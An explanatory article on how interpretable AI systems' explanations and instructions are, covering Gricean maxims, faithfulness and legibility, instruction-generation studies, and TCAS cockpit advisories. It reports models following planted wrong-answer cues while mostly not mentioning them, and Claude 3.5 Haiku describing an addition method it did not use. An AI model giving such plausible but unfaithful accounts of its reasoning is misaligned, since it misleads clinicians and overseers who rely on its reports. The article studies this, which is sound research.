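# Interpretability of Explanations and Instructions That AI Systems Give to People

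## What does it mean for an AI system's explanation or instruction to be interpretable?

Many AI systems now give people advice and instructions in ordinary language. A system may tell an engineer which command to run or a doctor which patient to refer, usually with a reason. A message that tells someone to do something is a *directive*, whether or not it includes a reason. The person who receives it and has to act on it, or decide whether to, is the *operator*. A *self-explanation* is the system's own account, in ordinary words, of why it produced an output.

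*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". The definition leaves open what the human has to understand. An operator can understand every word of a message and carry out its instruction exactly, even if the stated reason played no part in producing the system's output. An accurate explanation can also be so long or technical that the people who need it cannot use it.

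In an invented case, a clinic uses a language model as an assistant that reads patient records. A man of 58 comes in with chest pain, and the assistant shows the clinician this message: "Refer this patient for heart tests. His chest pain comes on when he climbs stairs, which suggests narrowed coronary arteries." She has a few minutes to decide. Testers later rerun the record with only his age changed, to 41, and the assistant recommends no referral. When they restore his age and delete the remark about the stairs, it recommends the referral as before. Each altered record is a *counterfactual*, an input changed to see whether the output changes too. A feature that makes a difference to the output is a *decision factor*. Age was a decision factor for this patient, but the link to climbing stairs cited in the message was not.

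### What the clinician has to get out of the message

To act well, the clinician needs to know exactly what to do, since "heart tests" could mean an ultrasound or a CT scan of the coronary arteries. She needs to know whether the advice still holds if the patient had a clear scan last year, or if his pain starts to come on at rest, when an outpatient referral would be too slow. She needs the reason for the advice and some idea of how sure the system is, because a recommendation that only just beat "no referral" is worth checking again. She also needs to know which result would rule out the heart as the cause, so that she can stop and look elsewhere.

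The message gives her a reason but only part of the action. Another version might read: "Book a CT scan of his coronary arteries within two weeks. If he gets pain at rest before then, send him to the emergency department. If the scan is clear, order no further heart tests." This version gives her the action, the conditions and the stopping point, but no reason and no indication of certainty, so she could follow it exactly and have no way to judge whether she should.

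Understanding a directive and obeying it are separate steps, a distinction the philosopher Paul Grice built into his account of imperatives (*Paul Grice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Someone who says "Close the door" intends the hearer to think that the speaker wants it closed and, partly for that reason, to form the intention of closing it. A clinician can likewise understand what a directive asks of her and refuse to do it. An interpretable directive has to make that understanding possible, but whether she follows it should depend on how good the reason is.

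Grice (1975) also supplied a well-known standard for the message itself in *Logic and Conversation*. He argued that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, and he sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims. *Quantity* means giving as much information as the purpose needs and no more. *Quality* means saying what is true and not making claims without adequate evidence. *Relation* means being relevant. *Manner* means being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity. Grice framed the maxims around exchanging information, but he called that framing too narrow and wanted the scheme to cover directing other people's actions too. One of his analogies already does this, since someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

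By this standard, "heart tests" violates Manner because it is ambiguous, and the missing stopping point violates Quantity. A confident tone would violate Quality if the evidence were nearly balanced. The maxims can also conflict. If the clinician wants a definite diagnosis but the record supports only a suspicion, the message cannot be as informative as she needs and still keep to the evidence. Stating the limit openly ("the record does not settle which test he needs") at least avoids giving her a false belief.

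Readers also use the maxims to infer more than the words contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Grice's example of a driver who remarks that she is low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. Unless the speaker adds that he doesn't know whether the station is open, she infers that it is, because the reply would be irrelevant if it were closed. Grice called such an inference a conversational *implicature*.

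The sentence about the stairs works the same way. The man's pain does come on when he climbs stairs, but the clinician infers that this led the assistant to recommend the referral, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. That inference is false, so she ends up with a false belief about the system even though every sentence on her screen can be true. Grice remarks that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and here the clinician could check every line of the message against all four maxims without finding the breach.

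### Justification and cause

Pain on exertion *justifies* the referral. A cardiologist would accept it as a reason, and the clinician can check it against the record and what she knows of heart disease. The patient's age *caused* the referral, in the sense that changing the age changes the output. In a good explanation, the same fact would both justify and cause the output, but this isn't guaranteed. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted in 2017 that a feasible explanation may not match the causal structure behind an output.

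Even if the referral is right, the clinician needs to know what caused the recommendation, because she will use the explanation to interpret the assistant's advice about later patients. The next patient is 41 and has the same pain when climbing stairs, but the assistant recommends no referral. If she learned from the earlier message that pain on exertion leads to a referral, she will conclude that something in his record is evidence against heart disease, when the only difference is that he is younger. Age is at least a legitimate factor in cardiology, but the assistant could have given exactly the same explanation about the stairs if the patient's postcode or a typing error in the record had changed its recommendation.

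### How a language model writes an answer and an explanation

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This loop produces both a recommendation, such as "Refer this patient", and the reason given for it, such as "His chest pain comes on when he climbs stairs". No separate component looks up and reports why the model recommended a referral. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give as their first reason for doubt that the explanation comes from the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. This is a reason for suspicion but not a proof. The same network produces both the answer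 and the explanation, so the explanation may reflect the network's tendencies even if no part of the network examines its own computation.

Whether a model's written reasoning can influence its answer depends on which it writes first. Let *x* be the patient's record together with the question, and *a* the answer. A model that gives a *post-hoc explanation* *e* first samples *a* from P(*a* | *x*), the probability of each answer given *x*, and then samples *e* from P(*e* | *x*, *a*). Because the explanation comes after the answer, it cannot have produced the answer and can at best describe what did. A *chain of thought* *c* is reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. The model samples *c* from P(*c* | *x*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *x*, *c*). The reasoning can influence the answer because it is now part of the input from which the network computes the answer. It may not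 do so, however, since the record alone may already make "refer" almost certain, whatever the chain contains.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared chains of thought with post-hoc explanations from the same models. They prompted the models to think step by step before answering, or to justify an answer they had already given without changing it. Other language models, acting as judges, then predicted the models' answers to altered versions of yes/no questions, with and without the explanation. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by 0.302 on average with chains of thought and by 0.315 with post-hoc explanations. For a stronger judge, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156. The explained models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, are all old by now, but on this evidence chains of thought are no more useful than post-hoc explanations for predicting a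 model's answers.

### Five properties, and a version of the message for each

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. The original message about the stairs is very plausible and easy to read, but it is the unfaithful one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. The judge would have been more wary of an unconvincing explanation.

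Real systems produce messages of this kind. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. A planted hint or bias like this is a *cue*. The models chose the cued wrong answer in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the cue in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51 percent of cases. The *verbalisation rate* is the share of cases in which an explanation mentions a cue that the answer followed. Claude's 51 percent approximates this rate, but it also counts cases in which the model did not follow the cue.

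Plausibility also depends on who is reading. The same team had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three systems' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The lay raters scored the systems almost the same on ease of understanding, trustworthiness and actionability, but the physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The ChatGPT replies that the physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for the lay raters to understand. The panel was tiny, and the lay raters were about 25 years old on average, so the result is only suggestive. Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness. That seems wrong, because a physician can judge whether a reply is medically sound and consistent, which is plausibility to an expert, but cannot see what led the model to produce it.

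*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the decision factors that produced the output. A faithful version of the message would read: "Refer this patient for heart tests, mainly because he is 58. With the same symptoms at 41, the recommendation would have been no referral." The clinician may well find this less convincing than the explanation about the stairs, but it gives her a reason she can object to, and she will not misread the assistant's advice on the younger man.

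*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the text, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the assistant shows its entire chain of thought, which is faithful but eleven pages long. The assistant considers acid reflux, drops it, returns to it, and restates the blood pressure four times. The text contains everything the clinician needs, but she will probably miss the deciding reason, the man's age, because it appears only in half a sentence on page nine.

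Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, called reasoning legible when it is "clear and easy to check", a somewhat stricter standard than ease of reading. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores length, repetition and backtracking, and also tests whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning when given part of it. Better presentation can partly make up for poor legibility. Felder and Miller (2025), in *ReTrace*, turned long reasoning texts into interactive diagrams. In their controlled study, users understood the reasoning more accurately from the diagrams than from the raw text, with less perceived effort.

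A chain of thought can be readable without showing the reader which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) introduces a measure of how much each reasoning step mattered for the answer, and compares it with what one can tell from the text alone. The text gave a fair indication of the important steps when the answer was wrong, but hardly any when it was correct. This is a problem for the clinician, because a good assistant's answers will mostly be correct. Legibility and faithfulness need not conflict, however. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a language model scored legibility. Training aimed only at faithfulness raised these scores by 1.5 points on average, while training aimed only at correct answers lowered them by 2.1.

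*Simulatability* is how accurately an observer can predict a system's outputs on given inputs. To improve it, the message might add: "This assistant recommends heart tests for men with chest pain from about the age of 50, whatever brings the pain on." The clinician could then predict that the assistant would not refer the patient of 41, whereas the original message would have led her to expect a referral. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulatability as the test of faithfulness, arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The paper gives an example similar to the invented one here, in which two patients' profiles differ only in age and the model reaches different conclusions about heart disease. It measures faithfulness by normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is how much the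 explanation improves an observer's predictions as a share of the greatest possible improvement.

*Actionability* is how well a message helps its reader decide and act. "This patient's age raises the model's estimate of cardiac risk" could be faithful and readable without helping the clinician decide what to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts as an action only a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. It grades actionability by how precisely the action is specified and how much evidence shows that it helps. The paper is about interpretability research in general, but its examples apply to clinical work. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and a map of the pixels that mattered does not tell her.

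Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the idea to self-explanations. They hold that a self-explanation can be highly actionable even when its faithfulness is questionable, but also that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They try to resolve this tension by treating a self-explanation as an argument, which people weigh on its merits. This works in the stairs example because the clinician can look at the record and knows what pain on exertion means, so the sentence is useful to her whatever caused the output. It is much less useful to an operator who lacks the training to check the argument, and it doesn't help anyone predict how the assistant will treat the next patient.

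### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers often test faithfulness by looking for a counterexample, a case in which the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because every explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so a counterexample can always be found. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure that would let people say when a method is faithful enough to use.

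Jacovi and Goldberg see two ways of grading faithfulness. The first is by model and task. The assistant's explanations might name the real decision factor in most skin referrals but in few heart referrals. The second is by region of the input space. Pain on exertion might decide the referral for patients in their late forties, who are near the borderline, but have no effect at 58. The same sentence about the stairs would then be faithful on one patient's record and unfaithful on another's. The clinician would want to know how often the stated reason is the real one for patients like the man in front of her. Jacovi and Goldberg left the mathematics of such a measure to others.

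In a later study, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how strongly each concept in a question affected a model's answer with how much weight the model's explanations gave it. On 30 medical licensing questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a 90 percent credible interval from 0.18 to 0.77, so its true score could be anything from poor to rather good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more capable models, scored lower. These models are long out of date, and 30 questions is a small sample. Still, facts about clinical tests tended to have large effects on the answers, while the explanations gave them anything from little weight to a lot, and test results are the kind of fact a clinician would most expect a medical explanation to get right.

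### Evaluation with real users

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, the most demanding of which tests real users on the real task. For the invented assistant, clinicians would decide on actual referrals with and without the explanations, and researchers would count the good decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with how much a human colleague's explanation would have helped. A less demanding level uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants may have to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (*forward simulation*), or say how the input would have to change for the output to change (*counterfactual simulation*). The least demanding level involves no people and scores a proxy, such as how few features an explanation uses. This score is useful only to the extent that earlier studies with people have shown that the proxy matters.

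The case for the expensive level of evaluation is that people need different explanations in different settings. Doshi-Velez and Kim point to how much time users have and what they already know. A decision at the bedside has to be made in minutes, while a scientist may have days. Volunteers who were not in a hurry might have coped with the eleven-page version of the message.

Yet a trial with real clinicians would not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in its input that supposedly led to its decision. In fact, it highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept the right outputs more often and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model made its decision. Any correlation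 between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce such a gain.

For similar reasons, they argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They do list forward simulation among the existing tests. In that test, the clinician predicts what the assistant will recommend for the 41-year-old man instead of judging the message about the stairs. Her prediction is then checked against the assistant's actual recommendation.

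## Do people carry out a machine's instructions as intended?

An instruction can fail whether or not the reason behind it is true. The operator may do the wrong thing, do the right thing in the wrong place, or work out what to do too late. Researchers can observe these failures by giving people instructions and recording what they do. The cleanest experiments use tasks in which the machine already has the correct action and only has to put it into words.

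### From a planner's command to a spoken sentence

*How to best say it?* (Kim and Tamrakar, 2021) describes a system of this kind for the blocks world, a simple test setting in which a machine plans a structure and a person places the blocks. For each step, the planner produces a command such as *move*(*b*, *p*), where *b* is a block and *p* is its target position, given as three coordinates. The command is exact, but people can't easily follow spoken coordinates, so the system replaces them with words, using a full description of the scene and a record of the earlier steps.

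The program starts by placing an imaginary copy of the block at *p* and listing every object to which that copy has a nameable relation, such as "on top of" or "behind". It counts rows and stacks as objects too, because people tend to see a line of blocks as one thing. It then looks for a description of each of these reference objects that fits nothing else in the scene. "The blue block" works if there is only one blue block. If there are several, and no other property singles out the right one, the program describes the block by its relation to another object, which it describes in the same way, up to a fixed limit. Each round adds a level of *depth*. "Put a block on top of it" has a depth of one, while a sentence that identifies the lower block as the one "at the back and on the left" has a depth of three.

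The program also writes versions that rely on what has just happened, such as "the block you just placed" or, when the person only has to repeat the last action, "Add one more". By now it has many sentences for the same position and has to choose one. Kim and Tamrakar wanted the sentence that people find easiest to act on, so they measured how long people took. They generated 543 directives from 66 scenarios, played them through a speech synthesiser, and timed people from the start of the speech to the completed action. Mean response time rose from 1.29 seconds at depth zero to 11.59 seconds at depth four. They then subtracted the length of the audio, put each person's times on a common scale, and fitted a linear cost function:

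*C* = *b* + Σ *c*(*k*, *d*) · *n*(*k*, *d*)

Here *n*(*k*, *d*) is the number of properties of type *k* (a colour, a spatial relation, a reference to an earlier step) that the sentence uses at depth *d*. The weight *c*(*k*, *d*) is the time each such property adds or saves, and *b* is a constant.

In "Put a block behind the stack", the relation "behind" adds 0.099 and the noun "stack" adds 0.021 to the constant of 0.039, for a total of about 0.16. Adding "you just made" to the end refers to an earlier step, which has a weight of −0.042, so the total falls to about 0.12. The longer sentence is therefore better by this measure. "Add one more" scores only the constant. Colours also have negative weights, presumably because a colour is quick to spot.

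A score based on sentence length would have ranked the two sentences about the stack in the opposite order. Subtracting the audio time favours the longer sentence, because the time spent listening to the extra words doesn't count. Someone waiting for the voice to finish might prefer the shorter one. The weights aren't very stable either. A reference to an earlier step saves time at depth one but adds 0.114 at depth two, and Kim and Tamrakar note this contradiction but don't explain it.

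They then asked 16 people to follow directives from their system and from a naive generator, which combined a block's properties without optimising anything. People acted correctly in 97 percent of 192 trials with the system's directives and in 74 percent of 80 trials with the naive ones. The average time was 20.2 seconds with the system's directives and 40.6 seconds with the naive ones. The cost function probably contributed little to the gain in accuracy, because people in the earlier timing study heard all kinds of candidate sentences and were still right at least 98 percent of the time at every depth. Those candidates had already passed the check that each description fits only one thing. It is unclear how much of the gain in speed came from that check, because nobody tested a version that had the check but not the cost function.

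### Directions through an unfamiliar building

Someone following directions through a building cannot see the whole scene, as the operator in the blocks world can, and one wrong turn spoils every later instruction. *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation* (Daniele, Bansal and Walter, 2016) presents a program that takes a map and a path and produces directions such as "walk forward twice. face the easel."

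The program first selects what to mention. It could give distances, furniture, floor patterns or turns, and people's preferences among these are hard to write down as rules. The program therefore learns the preferences from directions that people had written, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone was trying to achieve from their choices. It then produces a command in a small formal language with five actions (travel, turn, face, verify and find).

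A check for ambiguity follows. For a command *c*, a path *p* and a map *m*, the program computes

*P*(*c* | *p*, *m*) = δ(*c* | *p*, *m*) / Σⱼ δ(*c* | *p*ⱼ, *m*)

where δ is 1 if everything in the command is true of a path and 0 if it isn't, and the sum runs over all paths from the same starting point. If "turn and walk to the chair" fits three paths, it scores one third. The program keeps a command only if it scores above 0.99, which in practice means that it fits the intended path and no other. A neural network then translates the command into English, and a language model ranks the candidate sentences to weed out failures such as "so so a straight chair to your left".

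Daniele and colleagues scored their program's directions with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts how many word sequences, here of up to four words, a text shares with a human reference. The directions scored 72.18 percent when averaged over single sentences and 45.39 percent over the whole test set. BLEU penalises correct directions that use different words from the reference, so they also recruited 42 people online to follow directions through a virtual building. Across 441 runs, participants received directions written by either the program or a person, and steered from the keyboard with a first-person view.

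Participants reached the exact goal 4 percent more often with the program's directions than with human ones, and failed badly, ending more than two locations away, 6 percent less often. With little more than 200 runs for each kind of directions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Successful runs with the program's directions were also 9.5 seconds faster on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. The ratings differed more, with participants calling 72 percent of the program's directions easy or very easy to follow, against 52 percent of the human ones. The human directions were a modest standard, because they came from only six instructors and the researchers left their mistakes in, including confusions of left and right.

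One route shows how far a text score can diverge from people's performance. The human directions referred to "fish walled areas", which described most of the hallways in that part of the building. All five people who followed them failed to reach the goal, while all five who followed the program's directions reached it. BLEU uses the human text as its reference, so a program that had copied the failed directions word for word would have received a perfect score.

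### "Adjust vertical speed"

Participants in an experiment like this lose nothing by taking a wrong turn. Airline pilots have received instructions from TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, for more than 25 years, and radar and flight recorder data show how they responded. TCAS II uses the closing speed and vertical rates of two aircraft to predict whether they are about to come too close. If so, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken phrase accompanied by coloured zones on a cockpit instrument, green for the vertical speeds to fly and red for those to avoid. The advisory gives no reason, and under the standard, pilots should respond within five seconds.

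Often a TCAS instruction only requires the pilot to climb or descend more slowly. For example, an aircraft may be climbing fast towards its assigned altitude while another flies level 1,000 feet above that altitude. Air traffic control has made no error, but TCAS has no data on the assigned altitude, so it projects that the climb will continue. An earlier version of the software, 6.04a, announced "Reduce climb, reduce climb", and some pilots responded by climbing faster. *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation safety organisation, gives the likely explanation that crews sometimes missed the word "reduce" and heard an order to climb.

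The designers removed the word that pilots had misheard. Version 7.0, which became compulsory in Europe in 2000, announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" instead. This could not be mistaken for an order to climb, but it no longer told the pilot which way to adjust. The advisory always required a slower climb or descent, to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, and the pilot had to read the figure off the instrument. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) calls this advisory the only one that did not clearly communicate the exact manoeuvre.

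Pilots continued to respond incorrectly to TCAS instructions. Arino and colleagues describe two flights, in March 2003 and February 2005, on which TCAS told the pilots to limit their climb to 1,000 feet per minute and they increased it to more than 6,000. In the second case, the two aircraft were at exactly the same height at their closest point, 1.6 nautical miles apart. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* reports that EUROCONTROL reissued its advice after a series of such events, including one in which the pilot of an Airbus A319 sharply increased his climb. According to EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), monitoring found as many as 23 wrong responses a year, and instructions of this kind made up as many as two-thirds of all the advisories pilots received.

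Arino and colleagues also estimated the collision risk from opposite responses. In 3.93 million flight hours in French airspace in 2004 and 2005, they found 15 opposite responses that took an aircraft out of its assigned altitude, or 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated the chance of a collision at 1.41 × 10⁻³ per event, based on how close the aircraft came. Multiplying the two gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, which is about five times the tolerable rate for a catastrophic equipment hazard and equivalent to one collision in Europe every 15 years. Fifteen events are few for estimating collision risk, but even a much lower figure would have exceeded the limit.

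### Why the pilots got it wrong

Flight data from major European airlines showed that the errors occurred almost entirely with the limits of 2,000, 1,000 and 500 feet per minute, hardly ever with the limit of zero, and only on one type of display, the vertical speed indicator. The green zone on this dial lies among the climbing speeds both when TCAS tells the pilot to climb, which requires pulling the stick, and when it tells a climbing pilot to slow to 1,000 feet per minute, which requires pushing it. Arino and colleagues considered the main cause to be the misleading position of the green zone and the design of the advisory that put it there. The vague spoken phrase and a lack of training contributed.

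Someone who judged the phrase on its own would have missed this. Readability formulas mostly count syllables and words, so they give the same score to "Reduce climb, reduce climb", which pilots misheard, and "Level off, level off", which eventually replaced both earlier wordings. Each has four words and six syllables. Such a formula would correctly mark down "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", but for its eight syllables, which are unrelated to the missing direction or the green zone. A comprehension test on the ground might not have helped much either, because a pilot can know what the advisory means and still push or pull the wrong way when it sounds.

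That makes training an unpromising remedy, though regulators tried it. The European Aviation Safety Agency's safety bulletin *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009) reminded crews that the advisory always requires a lower vertical rate and told them to check the display. It also recommended that operators consider the new software once it was available. By then, European specialists were reporting that training alone had not worked, according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009). But in December 2008 the American regulator's representative questioned whether a cost-benefit analysis would justify refitting existing aircraft, when authorities could instead clarify the meaning of the old advisory and train pilots to comply with it.

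### One instruction in place of four

The new version, 7.1, replaced all four limits with zero and announced "Level off, level off", so the manoeuvre changed along with the words. Pilots level off on every flight, and the green zone for levelling off is next to zero, so they can't mistake it for an order to climb.

The change from TCAS version 7.0 to 7.1 compressed a policy, the rule by which a system chooses an action for each situation, so that people could carry it out. Version 7.0 chose one of four vertical speeds to suit the encounter. AeroSafety World explains that the system's designers had expected pilots to become comfortable keeping aircraft apart by adjusting their rates of climb and descent. TCAS could tell a crew to slow from 2,500 to 1,000 feet per minute in about three seconds. Version 7.1 gives the same instruction in every encounter where version 7.0 would have chosen among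 the four speeds. Such a change would normally sacrifice some theoretical performance in return for fewer human errors.

The simpler instruction, "Level off", also mostly did better in simulations by Arino and colleagues. They measured the *risk ratio*, which is the collision risk with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. In a scenario built to resemble real operations, version 7.0 scored 22.0 percent. A separate repair to the logic that reverses an advisory lowered this to 20.8 percent, and adding "Level off" lowered it to 20.5. Fine adjustment had sometimes left both aircraft moving in the same vertical direction, whereas levelling off stops the convergence sooner and often makes a second advisory unnecessary. Arino and colleagues expected a larger benefit in service, because their model scenarios left out the errors that the change was meant to prevent, in which pilots manoeuvre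 opposite to the instruction.

Compression left the new logic with fewer solutions to choose from, which slightly raised the risk ratio when one aircraft threatened from above while another threatened from below. Levelling off may not be the best way out of such encounters, but they are very rare. Some aircraft also level off hundreds of feet short of their assigned altitude, which controllers had to learn to expect.

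Before the change, 19 pilots from seven airlines flew a simulated return trip between Paris and Frankfurt, with up to seven advisories. Eighteen preferred "Level off" to "Adjust vertical speed", and one had no preference. They responded to "Level off" about as quickly and firmly as the standard specifies, but their responses to "Adjust vertical speed" were slower and weaker. One pilot, told to slow his descent, pushed the stick and descended faster until his colleague warned him. He was a native English speaker, so poor English can't have been the reason.

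### What pilots do with "Level off"

European rules required the new version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015. EUROCONTROL's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014) reports that a new kind of error had already appeared by August 2014, when at most a fifth of the aircraft covered by the rules had the new version. Some pilots overreacted and, instead of levelling off from a climb, began to descend, sometimes at a significant rate, which could bring them into conflict with another aircraft.

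A larger radar study, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, covered twelve months and more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. It checked the vertical speed of each aircraft 8, 12 and 16 seconds after the first advisory, leaving out advisories that had ended by then. Adding together its figures for climbing and descending aircraft gives these results for "Level off":

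| Time after the advisory | Advisories | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 759 | 43% | 11% | 42% | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 695 | 63% | 6% | 19% | 12% |
| 16 seconds | 624 | 64% | 5% | 11% | 21% |

Many of the "opposite" responses in the first row were probably late or unfinished, because a pilot who follows the standard exactly can still fail the check at eight seconds. The standard allows five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. A pilot who was climbing at 2,500 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 1,000 feet per minute at the check, and would level off just after ten seconds. Radar data that update only every four seconds add further error. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method of assessment that allows for reaction time.

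That explanation no longer holds at 16 seconds, when 68 of the 624 aircraft still counted as flying the opposite way and 128 had overshot in the required direction. The overshoots fit the overreaction that EUROCONTROL had noticed eight years earlier. Pilots still complied with "Level off" far better than with the other common advisories. After 16 seconds, they had correctly followed only 14 percent of 42 orders to climb and 23 percent of 39 orders to descend, though these samples are small. "Climb, climb" is a plain instruction, so something other than wording must account for much of the failure.

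It is harder to tell whether the new phrase made opposite responses rarer. In all 15 French cases from 2004 and 2005, the aircraft left its assigned altitude, whereas the later study classified every response by vertical speed, so the two counts are not comparable. Even if they were, a drop could not be attributed to the wording alone, because the manoeuvre and the display changed with it.

The radar data also cannot show why a pilot did not comply. The track looks the same whether the pilot misread the instrument or saw the other aircraft through the window and decided not to maneuver. Aviation specialists commonly assume that most non-compliance is a deliberate choice by pilots who can see the other aircraft, and that it occurs at low altitude, where pilots can see each other more easily. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also failed to follow orders to climb, or flew the opposite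 way, at high altitude. In a 2017 survey, a significant number of pilots admitted that crews often do not follow advisories. Some of these pilots presumably understood the advisory and chose not to follow it, and clearer wording would not change what they do.

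## Does an AI system have access to its own reasons?

An investigator can ask a pilot why they ignored an advisory, which radar cannot show. The answer helps only if the pilot knows the reason, and psychologists have found that people often don't know what influenced their own behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a mock consumer survey in a shop, where 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but their shares of the choices, from left to right, were 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent, so position had a large effect. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

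Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who give a reason usually haven't observed the process behind their choice, and rely instead on shared ideas about what makes a sensible reason. For example, a finer knit seems a more sensible reason for choosing a pair of stockings than its place at the end of the table. As evidence, they noted that people who had only heard an experiment described guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. On this account, participants can be right about their reasons only when the real cause happens to be the one anybody would guess.

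We can apply the same standard to a language model. If the assistant in the clinic had named the patient's age as its reason, it would have been right, but anyone who had read a cardiology textbook could have given the same answer. To establish that a model has access to its own reasons, an experiment has to show the model reporting something that an informed outsider could not have guessed.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

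Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in whatever way improves its predictions, so the model can become good at addition without being given a method. It also learns to write explanations of addition like the many in the text, but nothing in this training requires those explanations to match how the model itself adds.

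Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school.

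The researchers found two parallel paths inside the network. The first path estimates the sum at roughly 92, based on one number being near 36 and the other near 60. The second path uses only the last digits, and relies on a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results then combine to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The same components appeared when the researchers traced the answer in the longer exchange that included the question about method.

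The model's account is partly correct, because the network does combine the 6 and the 9. But researchers who traced the computation found no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. Someone who believed the account would also expect the wrong mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas the network answered 98 when researchers suppressed the features that register the final 6.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to do arithmetic in one way and to explain it in another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the same explanation more cautiously, saying that the model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, while it has to develop its own way of adding "in its head". The model, like the shoppers, gave the reason that anyone would have guessed.

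### How researchers traced the sum, and what tracing can miss

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of units called *features*. A penalty during training keeps almost all features inactive at any moment, which pushes each towards a single recognisable role. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at what activated it. For arithmetic, they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

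Next, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is how active feature *s* is, and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of its connection to feature *t* on this prompt. Keeping only the most influential features and connections leaves a graph of paths, such as the one from "ends in 6" through "6 + 9" to "ends in 5".

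The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original network by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

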